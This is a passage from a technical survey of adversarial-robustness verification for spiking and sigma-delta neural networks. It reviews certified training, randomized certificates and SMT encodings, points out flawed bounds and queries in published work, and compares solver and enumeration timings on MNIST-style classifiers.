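The networks run for ten steps in use, but Liang and colleagues trained the bounds over only three. One step was too few to capture how the neurons behave over time. With more than three, they suggest, the bounds became too loose to be useful, as one would expect given that uncertainty accumulates. More steps also slowed training. Each epoch took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training when the bounds covered one step, 7.7 times for three and 12.9 times for five.

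They tested the trained networks with a gradient attack on 300 examples from each of three datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and N-MNIST (MNIST digits recorded with an event camera). These are the error rates before and after robust training, under the strongest attack they tried on each network:

| Dataset and network | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
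| MNIST, fully connected | 0.3% → 5.0% | 50.0% → 24.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3% → 4.0% | 50.7% → 13.0% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 13.3% → 13.6% | 49.7% → 38.7% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 10.3% → 16.7% | 52.3% → 34.3% |
| N-MNIST, fully connected | 3.7% → 3.7% | 48.7% → 18.3% |
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 1.3% → 4.3% | 49.0% → 12.0% |

The main result is in the second row, where the error under attack fell from 50.7% to 13.0% while ordinary accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. With 300 examples, the drop in error is about 113 images, too many to easily be chance. Liang and colleagues write that their training made the networks harder to attack in all cases, but under the weakest attack on the convolutional FashionMNIST network, the error rose from 19.7% to 22.0%. That difference is only about seven images and could easily be chance.

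A larger doubt, which also applies to the defence by Wang and colleagues, is that some of the improvement may come from weakening the attacker's gradient, because training for tight bounds favours networks with few neurons near the threshold. The comparison is also only with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether the bounds work better than training on attacked images, which takes less computation.

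### Do the sampled bounds certify anything?

The finished network does not come with a proof, despite the name "certified training", because of how Liang and colleagues choose the input limits.

For spike inputs, the method picks a fraction ε of the positions at random and lets those bits be 0 or 1, while all other bits keep their original values. For images, it raises and lowers every pixel's brightness by ε/2 and converts both versions to spikes with the same random numbers. A bit can be 0 or 1 wherever the two spike trains differ. This happens with probability ε at each step for a grey pixel, and about half as often for a pixel that is fully black or white, as most MNIST pixels are, because its brightness can move in only one direction.

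If the bounds show that the decision cannot change, the proof holds for every combination of the free bits. With 50 free bits, it would cover about 10¹⁵ spike trains. But the attacker can also flip bits at other positions. With ε = 0.12, a particular set of five grey-pixel flips falls entirely within the free positions about once in 40,000 draws. Training repeatedly draws new positions, which pushes the network towards general robustness, but no finite number of draws guarantees it. The proof also covers only three steps, while the network runs for ten in use.

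Liang and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they can certify a spike input only after choosing the free positions and cannot guarantee robustness for a given number of flips. Their results therefore evaluate a training signal, using an ordinary attack as the test.

Their reason is that the search space "cannot be bounded". This is fair for image inputs, because the encoder can turn almost any grey image into almost any spike train, but it is too pessimistic for a fixed spike train, where the set of trains within Δ flips is large but finite. Subtracting the Δ largest reductions at each neuron, as described above, gives limits that hold wherever the flips occur. These limits can pass through S-IBP's later layers unchanged in form. They would be sound, but might well be too loose to certify many inputs.

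### A certificate for random encoding

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, cite S-IBP and S-CROWN but describe their own result as the first provable guarantee for spiking networks. Their encoder draws spikes at random, so the network chooses each class with some probability. They prove that these probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes, without bounding individual neurons.

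Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the runner-up. For T time steps, the most likely class stays the same as long as the changes to all pixels, added together, come to less than

(p₁ − p₂) / (2·T·3^(T−1)).

Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The probabilities come from repeated random runs, so the certificate can be wrong, with the chance of error set at 1%.

The bound shrinks very quickly as T grows. At four steps, the divisor 2·T·3^(T−1) is 216, so even a network that always gives the same answer can be certified only for a total change of about 0.0046. One brightness level out of 255 is about 0.0039, so even this certificate allows only one pixel to change by one level. For ordinary training, Mukhoty and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at five sizes of change, from 72.48% at the smallest to 37.01% at the largest. The four smaller sizes are below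 one brightness level, so only the 37.01% figure covers a change that is possible in an ordinary 8-bit image.

They suggest that a tighter analysis might help, and their own result for one time step provides one. If every spike is drawn independently, a class's probability changes by no more than the total change in the spike probabilities. Over T steps, each pixel controls T independent spikes, so changing its brightness by δ changes their probabilities by a total of Tδ. The factor 3^(T−1) is therefore unnecessary, and the divisor can be 2·T.

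| Time steps | Total brightness levels covered, published bound | With the divisor 2·T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 21 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 42 |
| 4 | 1 | 31 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 |

These figures are the maximum each bound can cover, for a network whose output never varies. Even the better figures are small compared with common attacks. For example, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels is a total change of 24,576.

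The certificate also applies to a different classifier from the one an SMT query checks. It concerns the most likely answer over many random encodings of an image, so a device that encodes each image once may still give another answer. However, the certificate covers changes to the image itself, which a proof about one fixed spike train cannot do.

### Other formal methods since 2025

Recent formal work on spiking networks also addresses questions other than adversarial robustness. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) model small circuits of neurons that spike at random and check how they respond over time. They build larger circuits from these parts, using contracts that state what each part may assume and must guarantee. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) uses a proof assistant,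 a program that checks mathematical proofs, to study leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and small circuits of them.

Exploring a circuit's states directly is difficult because their number explodes as the circuit grows. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this as the common limitation of earlier approaches, including that of Yao and colleagues, and addresses it by merging states it treats as equivalent. Interval bounds also treat many states as one, but they were designed for layered networks with hundreds of inputs. None of these three works propagates such bounds through a spiking classifier. Das, however, combines derived bounds with an SMT encoding for sigma-delta networks.

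## Constraints and bounds for sigma-delta networks

In *Sigma-Delta Quantized Networks*, O'Connor and Welling (2016) designed sigma-delta networks to save computation on video, where consecutive frames are usually similar. A conventional network recomputes everything for every frame. In a sigma-delta network, each neuron sends only the change in its value since the last frame, or nothing if its value hasn't changed, and the receiving neurons add up the changes.

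In each frame, a hidden neuron adds the weighted changes it receives to a running total (the sigma part), applies an activation function such as ReLU, rounds the result to a whole number, and sends the difference from the previous rounded value (the delta part). Input neurons only round and take differences, and output neurons only add. Unlike a spike, a change can be any whole number, positive or negative.

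Coarser rounding saves more computation but reduces accuracy. O'Connor and Welling tested this on MNIST digits ordered so that similar images follow one another. The original network had an error rate of 2.24% and needed about 107,000 operations per image, even when it skipped zeros. One sigma-delta version needed 41,000 operations and had an error rate of 3.28%, while the coarsest needed 19,000 and had an error rate of 14.6%.

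### A network with one output

Das illustrates the operation using a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. The first hidden neuron has weights 2, 5 and −3, the second has weights 1, 2 and 2, and the output neuron has weights 2 and −3. The network has no biases, and its activation function leaves values unchanged.

| Frame | Input | Rounded input | Changes sent | Hidden totals | Changes sent by hidden neurons | Output |
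|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.2, 1.1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 11, 5 | 9, 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3.3, 0.9, 0.1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 11, 5 | 0, 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.9, −1, 0 | 3, −1, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | 1, 1 | −10, −4 | −1 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 13, 6 | 12, 5 | 8 |

At frame 2, for example, the first hidden neuron receives 2·2 + 5·1 = 9 and adds it to its previous total of 2. The output neuron then receives 2·9 − 3·4 = 6 and adds it to its previous total of 1. The network's answer is 7, the most frequent output over the five frames. A classifier labels each frame according to the highest output total, then answers with the most frequent label.

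The third frame differs slightly from the second but produces the same output, which Das takes as a sign that sigma-delta networks resist perturbations. Rounding hides small changes only in values whose fractional part is not close to 0.5. If an attacker raises the first input from 3.3 to 3.6, it rounds to 4 and the output becomes 8.

### The constraints

Das writes the network as five groups of constraints, plus a sixth for the bounds. For neuron i at step t, x is its value, r the rounded value, d the change it sends, y its running total and o its output after the activation function:

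- ξ0, the start: x, r and y are all 0 at step 0.
- ξ1, rounding: r(t) is x(t) rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up.
- ξ2, the change: d(t) = r(t) − r(t−1).
- ξ3, the running total: yᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ·dⱼ(t) + bᵢ, where j runs over the neurons that feed neuron i and bᵢ is the bias.
- ξ4, the ReLU: o(t) = y(t) if y(t) is positive, otherwise 0.
- ξ5, the bound: y(t) stays between a lower and an upper limit that Das derives beforehand.

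Everything except the rounding and the ReLU is a linear equation. Rounding is harder for the solver than a spike threshold because each step can produce any of many whole numbers, not just 0 or 1. The formula therefore needs whole-number variables as well as real ones. It may also round halves differently from the deployed program. The Python libraries PyTorch and NumPy round halves to the nearest even number, so they turn 2.5 into 2, while ξ1 gives 3.

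The constraints as printed do not connect one layer to the next. ξ4 computes a hidden neuron's output as o, but ξ1 rounds x, and no constraint sets x equal to o. The solver could then assign the hidden neurons any values and would find an "attack" on almost any network. Das reports many robust verdicts, so his program presumably connects the layers. Anyone implementing the printed list has to add x(t) = o(t) for every hidden neuron.

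An implementer also has to decide how often to add the bias. Constraint ξ3 adds it at every step, so a bias of 0.5 contributes 8 to the total by frame 16. O'Connor and Welling's network adds it only once, at the beginning, so its contribution stays at 0.5. Das's bound has the same growing term as ξ3, so his bound and constraints are consistent with each other, but the constraints don't describe a sigma-delta network converted from a conventional one by O'Connor and Welling's method.

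### The bound ignores the sign of the weight

Suppose every value that feeds a neuron lies between α and β. Das's lemma, which ξ5 adds to the query, claims that

Σw·α + t·b ≤ y(t) ≤ Σw·β + t·b.

The lemma's bound is correct if no weight is negative. A negative weight reverses the ends of an interval, and the lemma does not account for this. In the example, the first hidden neuron has weights 2, 5 and −3 and inputs between −1 and 4. The weights sum to 4, so the printed bound runs from −4 to 16. But the inputs 4, 4 and −1 give 8 + 20 + 3 = 31, and the inputs −1, −1 and 4 give −2 − 5 − 12 = −19, so the true range is −19 to 31. A verifier that relies on the printed bound would miss an attack that drives this neuron above 16 or below −4.

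The error gets worse when a neuron's weights sum to less than zero. The lower limit then exceeds the upper one by the positive amount (Σw)·(α − β), so no number satisfies both. The output neuron in Das's example has weights 2 and −3, which sum to −1. With hidden values between −19 and 31, the printed bound requires its total to be at least 19 and at most −31. One such neuron in the network makes every query UNSAT, so the network is reported as robust regardless of its behaviour. If the weights sum to exactly zero, the bound fixes the total at t·b, which is also wrong.

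Where a weight is negative, the correct bound swaps α and β, so the lower limit uses β and the upper limit uses α. The term t·b does not change.

If α and β describe the values before rounding, one must round them first, because an input between 0.4 and 0.6 can round to 0 or 1, both outside that interval.

A short Z3 program confirms the corrected range over five frames:

```python
from z3 import *

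w = [2, 5, -3]
old, y = [0, 0, 0], 0                            # start
net = Solver()

for t in range(1, 6):
    x = [Real(f"x{i}_{t}") for i in range(3)]
    net.add([And(v >= -1, v <= 4) for v in x])
    r = [ToInt(v + Q(1, 2)) for v in x]          # round
    d = [r[i] - old[i] for i in range(3)]        # take the change
    y = y + sum(w[i] * d[i] for i in range(3))   # add it up
    old = r

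def ask(query):
    net.push()
    net.add(query)
    print(net.check())
    net.pop()

ask(y > 16)     # sat: the printed upper limit is too low
ask(y > 31)     # unsat
ask(y < -19)    # unsat
```

The lemma's proof has a second fault, which also affects positive weights. Das proves the bound by induction. To find the lowest possible total at step k + 1, he adds the largest possible drop to the highest possible total at step k, although the actual total at step k may be lower. The bound still holds for positive weights, because a value can drop by the full amount only from its maximum, but the proof doesn't use this fact.

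The error probably did not affect the published results in this form. A trained network almost certainly has some neurons whose weights sum to less than zero, and the lemma as written would give those neurons empty intervals. Das's bounded version could not have found attacks if even one interval were empty, but it found them on several sequences. Das also handles signs correctly when he later bounds convolutions, which suggests that the lemma contains a slip and that the program may compute the bounds differently. The Indian Statistical Institute's repository record for Das's dissertation lists the thesis and a plagiarism report but no code, so outsiders cannot use it to check the program. Anyone who reuses the method, from the dissertation or from the conference paper that Das, Banerjee and Mohalik presented in June 2025, should check the signs first.

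### The query negates a definition

The printed query has another fault, and this one makes every network look vulnerable. Das asks the solver for an input that satisfies the budget and the network's constraints but not the decision formula. That decision formula joins two statements with "and":

1. Each frame's label is the class with the highest output.
2. No label is more frequent than the original class.

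The first statement defines a frame's label, and only the second is a claim about robustness. If the whole formula is false, either the original class has lost the vote or some frame has the wrong label. Nothing else in the query fixes the labels, so the solver can set them freely. Suppose class 1 has output 5 and class 2 has output 1. The solver can label the frame as class 2, which makes the first statement false, and return SAT without changing the input.

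The remedy is to keep the definition outside the negation:

(budget) and (network) and (every label is correct) and not (the original class keeps the vote).

The definition of a label also needs correcting. As printed, it requires the label to equal every class number at once, which is impossible with two or more classes. It should require that if the label is j, output j is at least as high as every other output.

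If any neuron has an empty interval, the query is UNSAT regardless of the decision formula. Otherwise, the faulty negation makes it SAT, so the two faults do not cancel. Das reports both robust and non-robust sequences, so his program must differ from the printed formulas, and the formulas alone are not enough to reproduce his results.

### Checking each frame on its own

Das's constraints link every frame to the previous one through the running totals. But the output in the example depends only on the current frame. If the rounded inputs are a, b and c, the hidden totals are 2a + 5b − 3c and a + 2b + 2c, and the output is

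2·(2a + 5b − 3c) − 3·(a + 2b + 2c) = a + 4b − 12c.

This gives 1, 7, 7, −1 and 8 for the five frames without any reference to earlier ones. The changes cancel when a neuron adds them up:

(r(1) − r(0)) + (r(2) − r(1)) + … + (r(t) − r(t−1)) = r(t) − r(0) = r(t).

With ξ3's bias at every step, the running total is therefore

y(t) = Σw·r(t) + t·b.

The same cancellation occurs in each later layer, because a hidden neuron's output depends only on its current total. O'Connor and Welling proved that a sigma-delta network computes the same function as a network that rounds its values, so its output doesn't depend on earlier frames. They used this result to show that the savings in computation don't change the network's output. Neither they nor Das used it to split up the verification problem. The method below is derived from the two works and has not been published or tested.

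In Das's frame budget, only Δ, the number of frames that may change, connects one frame to another. One can therefore check each frame separately, testing for every other class whether a change within δ and ε can give the frame that label. With ten classes, a window of 16 frames needs at most 144 queries, each containing a single copy of the network, whereas Das's query contains 16 linked copies.

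Simple counting then combines the answers. Take a rival class k and ask how many votes each frame could contribute to closing the gap between k and the original class:

- turning a vote for the original class into a vote for k closes it by 2;
- turning a vote for the original class into a vote for a third class closes it by 1;
- turning a vote for a third class into a vote for k closes it by 1.

The attacker's best choice is the Δ frames with the largest contributions. In the following example, the network's decision is 9 and the rival is 4:

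| Frame | Original label | Labels an attack can produce | Most it can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9, 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 7, 4 | 1 |

Class 9 leads class 4 by three votes to one. Changing one frame reduces this lead by at most 2, which produces a tie. Changing frames 1 and 5 reduces it by 3, and the labels become 4, 9, 9, 4 and 4, so class 4 wins. The same calculation for class 7 also gives a tie with one changed frame. If ties keep the original class, the network is robust for Δ = 1 but not for Δ = 2.

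This procedure gives an exact answer if the solver settles every one-frame query. If a query times out, the verifier can assume the attacker succeeds there. A "robust" verdict is still sound, but the procedure is no longer complete.

Working on single frames also allows much tighter bounds. If ε is a whole number, changing δ inputs by at most ε moves a first-layer neuron's total by at most ε times the sum of its δ largest absolute weights. At frame 2 in Das's example, the first hidden neuron has a total of 11. An attacker who may change one input by 1 can keep that total only between 6 and 16, whereas it can range from −19 to 31 when all three inputs can take any value from −1 to 4.

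The bounds still lose precision in later layers. Passing the hidden ranges through the output weights gives limits of −98 and 77 for the output neuron, while the formula a + 4b − 12c gives −53 and 32. The first interval is sound, but it is wider because it does not account for both hidden neurons receiving the same inputs.

Because of the cancellation, earlier frames do not influence a later frame's label in Das's model. Das found fewer successful attacks with longer windows and suggests that dependencies over time make the network more stable. A longer window can instead help through the vote, because the attacker may have to change more frames to overturn a larger majority.

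Real programs only approximate the exact cancellation. O'Connor and Welling note that numerical errors can cause small differences between the sigma-delta network and the rounding network. The separation also fails if the budget limits a total across all frames, if frames can move in time, or if neurons hold back small changes, as they do in Das's larger network.

### Thresholds in PilotNet

PilotNet predicts a car's steering angle from dashboard camera images. Das proposes to verify a sigma-delta version, which adds convolution layers to the network above, as well as a threshold below which a neuron sends nothing.

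Its delta module adds the change since the last frame to any residual, the change it has not yet sent. If the sum exceeds the threshold µ in magnitude, the module sends all of it and resets the residual to zero. Otherwise, it sends nothing and keeps the sum as the residual for the next frame, so small changes accumulate until their total is large enough to send.

Das traces this through three 5 × 5 images with an input threshold of 0.5. Between the second and third images, only two of the 25 pixels have accumulated enough change to send. They cause two changes in the first convolution layer and none in the second, where the threshold is 1, so the output stays at 2.8. However, the accumulated change at both pixels is exactly 0.5, and the printed procedure sends a change only if it is *greater* than the threshold, so it would send nothing for the third image.

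With the threshold, the network's computation again depends on its history, because the value a receiving neuron uses depends on earlier values as well as the current one. Suppose µ = 0.5 and a value falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The change of −0.4 is too small to send, so the receiving neuron still uses 1.0. If the value instead rises from 0 to 0.6, the module sends the change of 0.6 and the receiving neuron has the correct value.

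Carrying a residual does not by itself cause this dependence on earlier values. *Temporally Efficient Deep Learning with Spikes* (2017) proves that rounding each change and carrying the remainder forward is equivalent to rounding the running sum and then taking differences, so the receiver's copy is always the rounded current value. With PilotNet's threshold, the copy is instead the value at the time of the last message, so it depends on when that message was sent.

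For an SMT encoding, one variable per neuron and step can represent the receiver's copy, S:

S(t) = x(t) if |x(t) − S(t−1)| > µ, otherwise S(t−1).

The solver can express this directly. Das writes out constraints for the convolution and its input limits, but not for the threshold or the residual. His earlier ξ2 cannot replace the missing constraints because it always sends the full change.

A convolution moves a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is easy to encode because each sum is one linear equation. Das's second convolution, for example, moves a 3 × 3 grid two pixels at a time over a 5 × 5 image with a border of zeros, which gives nine sums.

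### Three bounds that do not hold

Das derives limits for each part of the PilotNet network to narrow the solver's search. Several of these limits exclude values the network can produce.

The limits on a neuron's messages are too narrow even when the neuron is unaltered. For values between α and β, Das gives α − β + µ as the most negative change that the module can send. If a pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and µ is 0.5, this limit is −0.5, but a pixel that goes from 1 to 0 sends −1.

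Another lemma claims that if the attacker can change each input by less than the threshold, no message can change its sign. Das argues that the current value and the last transmitted value can each move by at most ε, so their difference moves by at most 2ε. But an attacker can also stop a message from being sent, which may leave the receiver's copy far from where it would have been. With µ = 1 and ε = 0.9:

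| | Value at frame 1 | Message | Value at frame 2 | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | +1.8 | 0.75 | −1.05 |
| Altered | 0.9 | none | 1.65 | +1.65 |

Each value changes by only 0.9, yet the second message turns from negative to positive.

Das uses these signs in his convolution bounds, which correctly separate positive from negative weights, unlike the bound for the simpler network. But if a message was originally negative, the rules allow only values of −µ or lower. They exclude 0, which is the message's value when an attacker prevents it.

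The last lemma concerns the running total that follows a convolution. Suppose each convolution result lies between p and q, and let |W| be the sum of the weights' absolute values. Das claims that after t steps the total lies between

t·p + (t−1)·|W|·µ and t·q − (t−1)·|W|·µ.

His proof is again by induction and considers two cases at each step, depending on whether a neuron sends a message. In the case without a message, he shows that the total lies in an interval wider than the one he needs, then concludes that the bound holds because the wider interval contains the narrower one. This doesn't follow, because a total in the wider interval can lie outside the narrower one, just as a number between 0 and 10 need not lie between 4 and 6.

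A silent input gives a counterexample to the lemma. For one connection of weight 1, with µ = 1, p = 0 and q = 2, nothing is sent if the input stays at zero for two frames, so the total remains 0. The lemma bounds it between 1 and 3. Used as a constraint, the lemma would exclude this input from the solver's search, along with any attack that depends on it.

The receiver's copy, S(t), gives a simpler bound because it is always either zero or a value that the sending neuron had at the current or an earlier frame. If those values lie between α and β, S(t) lies between min(α, 0) and max(β, 0). Applying the sign-aware bound for a weighted sum to these limits, with t·b for the bias, gives a range that contains every possible total. Apart from the bias, this range doesn't widen with time. Like the frame-by-frame check, the bound follows from the network's definition but is untested.

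### Simplifying the network before solving

Even with correct bounds, a convolutional network over many frames may be too large for the solver. Das therefore proposes abstraction refinement, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible behaviors include all of the original's. The method is common for conventional networks. Li, Song and Li (2026) describe it in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* as repeatedly tightening an over-approximated model.

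Das's small example has an input x between −2 and 2 and two hidden neurons that both copy it. Their values cancel at the output, which is always 0. To simplify this network, the verifier removes the connection into one hidden neuron and lets that neuron take any value from −2 to 2. The output can now be anything from −4 to 4, which is enough to show that the original network's output cannot reach 5.

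If the query were instead whether the output can reach 3, the solver would return SAT, perhaps with x = 2 and the freed neuron at −1. The verifier would then run the original network on x = 2, get 0, and reject the attack as spurious. It would restore some of what it removed and run the solver again. This loop ends when the solver returns UNSAT or finds an attack that also works on the original network. In the worst case, the verifier restores the entire network and saves no work.

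For PilotNet, Das suggests freeing neurons close to the output, because everything that feeds only those neurons can then be removed. This saves the most computation but loses the most information about how neurons depend on each other. Liu et al. (2022) identify this as a central difficulty for conventional networks, because a coarse abstraction may produce many spurious counterexamples and so require more refinement.

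The limits on the freed neurons come from the bounds in the previous subsection. The method cannot detect an error in these bounds because it checks SAT answers against the original network but accepts UNSAT answers without checking them. If a freed neuron's interval is too narrow, the simpler network may be unable to reproduce a real attack, and the verifier will report that the original network is safe. Sound bounds therefore matter even more here than in an ordinary query, where the network's equations still constrain every neuron.

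PilotNet also needs a new property because it outputs an angle, so properties based on a predicted class or a vote don't apply. A designer would have to decide how far the angle may move, and perhaps for how many frames. Das leaves this choice open and reports no completed verification of PilotNet, so there are no verdicts or solver times. He writes that initial experiments made verification more tractable but that few results scaled to more complex architectures, and he leaves evaluation on the full PilotNet to future work.

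## How long the checks take and what they have settled

*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* tested the yes-or-no encoding on networks for Iris and MNIST. An Iris flower has four measurements, so with one input neuron per measurement and five time steps, an attacker can flip a spike in 20 places, compared with 3,920 for an MNIST image. Seong and colleagues describe the tested networks as relatively small, and the method as very hard to use in practice because it needs so much computation. They also ran rate-encoded checks of this kind as a baseline for their own temporal encoding, and their measurements show how much computation the checks need.

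### Z3 on 10 and 20 hidden neurons

Seong and colleagues compared the two encodings on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, five time steps and Δ = 1. The smaller networks each have about 7,900 weights. For each network, they checked 14 fixed images once each, on a server with a terabyte of memory. They stopped rate-encoded checks after about 250,000 seconds (almost three days) on MNIST and about 150,000 seconds on FashionMNIST.

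| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Encoding | Robust | Not robust | Timed out | Mean time if robust | Mean time if not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | rate | 0 | 14 | 0 | – | 3,657 s |
| MNIST | 10 | temporal | 11 | 3 | 0 | 2,660 s | 1,616 s |
| MNIST | 20 | rate | 0 | 12 | 2 | – | 46,000 s |
| MNIST | 20 | temporal | 12 | 2 | 0 | 17,000 s | 10,000 s |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | rate | 0 | 1 | 13 | – | 97,000 s |
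| FashionMNIST | 10 | temporal | 3 | 11 | 0 | 3,074 s | 1,716 s |
| FashionMNIST | 20 | rate | 0 | 1 | 13 | – | 73,000 s |
| FashionMNIST | 20 | temporal | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14,000 s | 10,000 s |

With rate encoding, Z3 settled 28 of the 56 checks and found an attack in each. Proving robustness usually takes longer than finding an attack, because the solver can stop at the first attack but must rule out every allowed input before it can return UNSAT. Some of the 28 unsettled checks may therefore be cases where the network is robust. With temporal encoding, Z3 settled all 56 checks and proved robustness in 31 of them.

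This doesn't show that temporal encoding makes networks more robust. Seong and colleagues trained the rate-encoded and temporally encoded networks separately and with different methods, so their weights differ. With 10 hidden neurons, accuracy was 52% for rate encoding and 59% for temporal encoding, and with 20 it was 61% and 79%. The outputs are also read differently, by spike count for rate encoding and by first spike for temporal encoding.

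The attackers differ too. Under rate encoding, the attacker may add or delete any one spike. Under temporal encoding, the attacker may only move one spike by one step, and with five steps most of those moves come too late to affect the decision. The temporal checks are therefore easier to pass. Pictures of clothing have fewer black pixels, so more of the shifts can matter, which may be why only three of the 14 FashionMNIST images passed with ten hidden neurons, compared with 11 MNIST images.

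A network that is right only 59% of the time would misread about six of 14 randomly chosen images, so some of the robust verdicts may show only that the network keeps giving the same wrong answer when the image is perturbed.

Only the times for non-robust images can be used to compare speed. On MNIST, temporal encoding was 2.3 times as fast as rate encoding with ten hidden neurons and 4.6 times as fast with 20, but these ratios come from only three and two temporal cases, respectively. The time a solver takes to find an attack also depends partly on luck. The times for the 14 rate-encoded checks had a standard deviation of 2,936 seconds, nearly as large as their mean. FashionMNIST provides better evidence for temporal encoding, which settled all 28 checks there, while rate encoding settled two.

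Solver time still grew with network size under temporal encoding. Doubling the hidden layer from 10 to 20 neurons made the MNIST checks take about six times as long. Seong and colleagues tested only sizes within this range, which is so short that exponential growth of about 20% per neuron is hard to distinguish from cubic growth.

Extra time steps also made the checks take longer. Two temporal checks on FashionMNIST, with 20 hidden neurons and six steps, ran for more than 80,000 seconds without an answer. No MNIST check with rate encoding finished at seven or more steps.

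### Trying every perturbation instead

Seong and colleagues had expected verification time to depend only on Δ and the number of input neurons. Because it also rose steeply with the number of time steps, they suspected that the solver was the problem and wrote a direct counterexample search that doesn't use one. The search builds each altered input by going through the pixels in order, picking a shift that the remaining budget allows and subtracting its size, until the budget is used up. It runs the network on each altered input and returns SAT as soon as a prediction changes, or UNSAT if none does.

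The search only tries spike shifts that total exactly Δ, so a single run skips smaller ones. This is probably harmless on MNIST. If Δ is 2 and an attack needs only one step, the search can use the other step to move a black pixel's spike from the last time step to the one before, which is still too late to affect the decision. On an image with no such pixel, the search could miss an attack.

On the temporally encoded networks above, the search found the same totals of robust and non-robust images as Z3. With 10 hidden neurons, it took 0.161 seconds on average for the robust MNIST images, and Z3 took about 16,500 times as long. With 20 hidden neurons, it took 0.168 seconds, and Z3 took about 100,000 times as long.

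These times were too short to show how the search scales, so Seong and colleagues tested much larger MNIST networks. The times below are averages for the robust images.

| Time steps | Hidden neurons | Robust at Δ = 1 | Time at Δ = 1 | Robust at Δ = 2 | Time at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 11 of 14 | 2.0 s | 11 of 14 | 635 s |
| 128 | 512 | 13 of 14 | 3.2 s | 13 of 14 | 891 s |
| 192 | 512 | 14 of 14 | 4.0 s | 14 of 14 | 1,138 s |
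| 256 | 512 | 14 of 14 | 5.1 s | 14 of 14 | 1,752 s |
| 256 | 384 | 13 of 14 | 4.7 s | 13 of 14 | 1,512 s |
| 256 | 256 | 14 of 14 | 2.2 s | 13 of 14 | 927 s |
| 256 | 128 | 11 of 14 | 1.4 s | 11 of 14 | 607 s |

Quadrupling either the number of steps or the number of hidden neurons made the search take two to four times as long. This is expected, because a larger network mainly makes each run longer.

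Passing at Δ = 1 does not guarantee passing at Δ = 2. On the network with 256 hidden neurons, all 14 images passed at Δ = 1, but one failed at Δ = 2, and the search took 609 seconds to find the attack. The search found other attacks almost immediately, including one at Δ = 2 in 0.002 seconds with 128 steps and 512 hidden neurons. The printed procedure lists every altered input before it runs the network on any of them, which would take far longer than 0.002 seconds, so the actual program presumably generates them one at a time.

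A given Δ allows a smaller change in brightness when the run has more steps, so the better verdicts at 192 and 256 steps do not necessarily mean that longer runs make networks more robust. With a linear encoding rule, shifting a spike by one step corresponds to about 64 of the 255 brightness levels in a five-step run, about four levels in a 64-step run, and one level in a 256-step run. At 256 steps, Δ = 2 therefore covers a total change of two brightness levels across the whole image, whereas the common attack that changes every pixel by up to eight levels could shift the spikes by as many as 6,272 steps in total.

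### When enumeration beats a solver

Trying every allowed input takes the time of one network run multiplied by the number of inputs. Interdependence among the network's equations slows a solver down but does not affect this time. Trying every input is therefore faster than using a solver when there are few of them.

Seong and colleagues did not try enumeration on the rate-encoded networks. With at most one flip, there are 3,921 inputs, including the original. One run on the temporally encoded network with ten hidden neurons took between 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds. At that speed, all 3,921 runs would take less than a second, and even runs 50 times as slow would finish within a minute. Enumeration could therefore almost certainly have settled all 28 checks that Z3 left unsettled after days of running. Dikmen tested a speech classifier exhaustively in the same way, with one timing shift at a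 time.

The list grows very quickly with the budget. On the network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 steps, raising Δ from 1 to 2 multiplied the time by about 340. If the time per run stays the same, Δ = 3 would take 5 to 11 days per image, depending on how many spikes can move in both directions, and Δ = 4 would take years.

The runs are independent, so they can be divided among many processors. Seong and colleagues suggest using graphics processors. But at these sizes each extra unit of Δ multiplies the work by roughly 150 to 500, so a thousand processors would raise the largest Δ that can be checked in the same time by about one.

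Leaving out inputs that cannot affect the decision would also reduce the number of runs. About 150 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST image are not black. At Δ = 2, a search that moved only their spikes would need about a tenth as many runs. This assumes that late input spikes have no effect on the decision, which is true for the encoding as printed but needs to be confirmed for the program that runs the network.

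Some budgets allow too many altered inputs to check one by one. If each of the 784 spikes may move by one step, as timing noise in a sensor might cause, there are at least 10²³⁶ altered inputs. If inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many. A proof then has to cover whole sets of inputs at once, using a solver, interval bounds or both.

A solver might also be faster than enumeration at moderate budgets, if its running time grew more slowly than the number of inputs to check. For the MNIST network with ten hidden neurons, enumeration at Δ = 3 would take roughly five to 18 hours per image, compared with the 44 minutes Z3 took at Δ = 1. Seong and colleagues report no solver times above Δ = 1, so their experiments do not show whether the solver becomes faster than enumeration at larger budgets.

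### Sigma-delta networks with and without bounds

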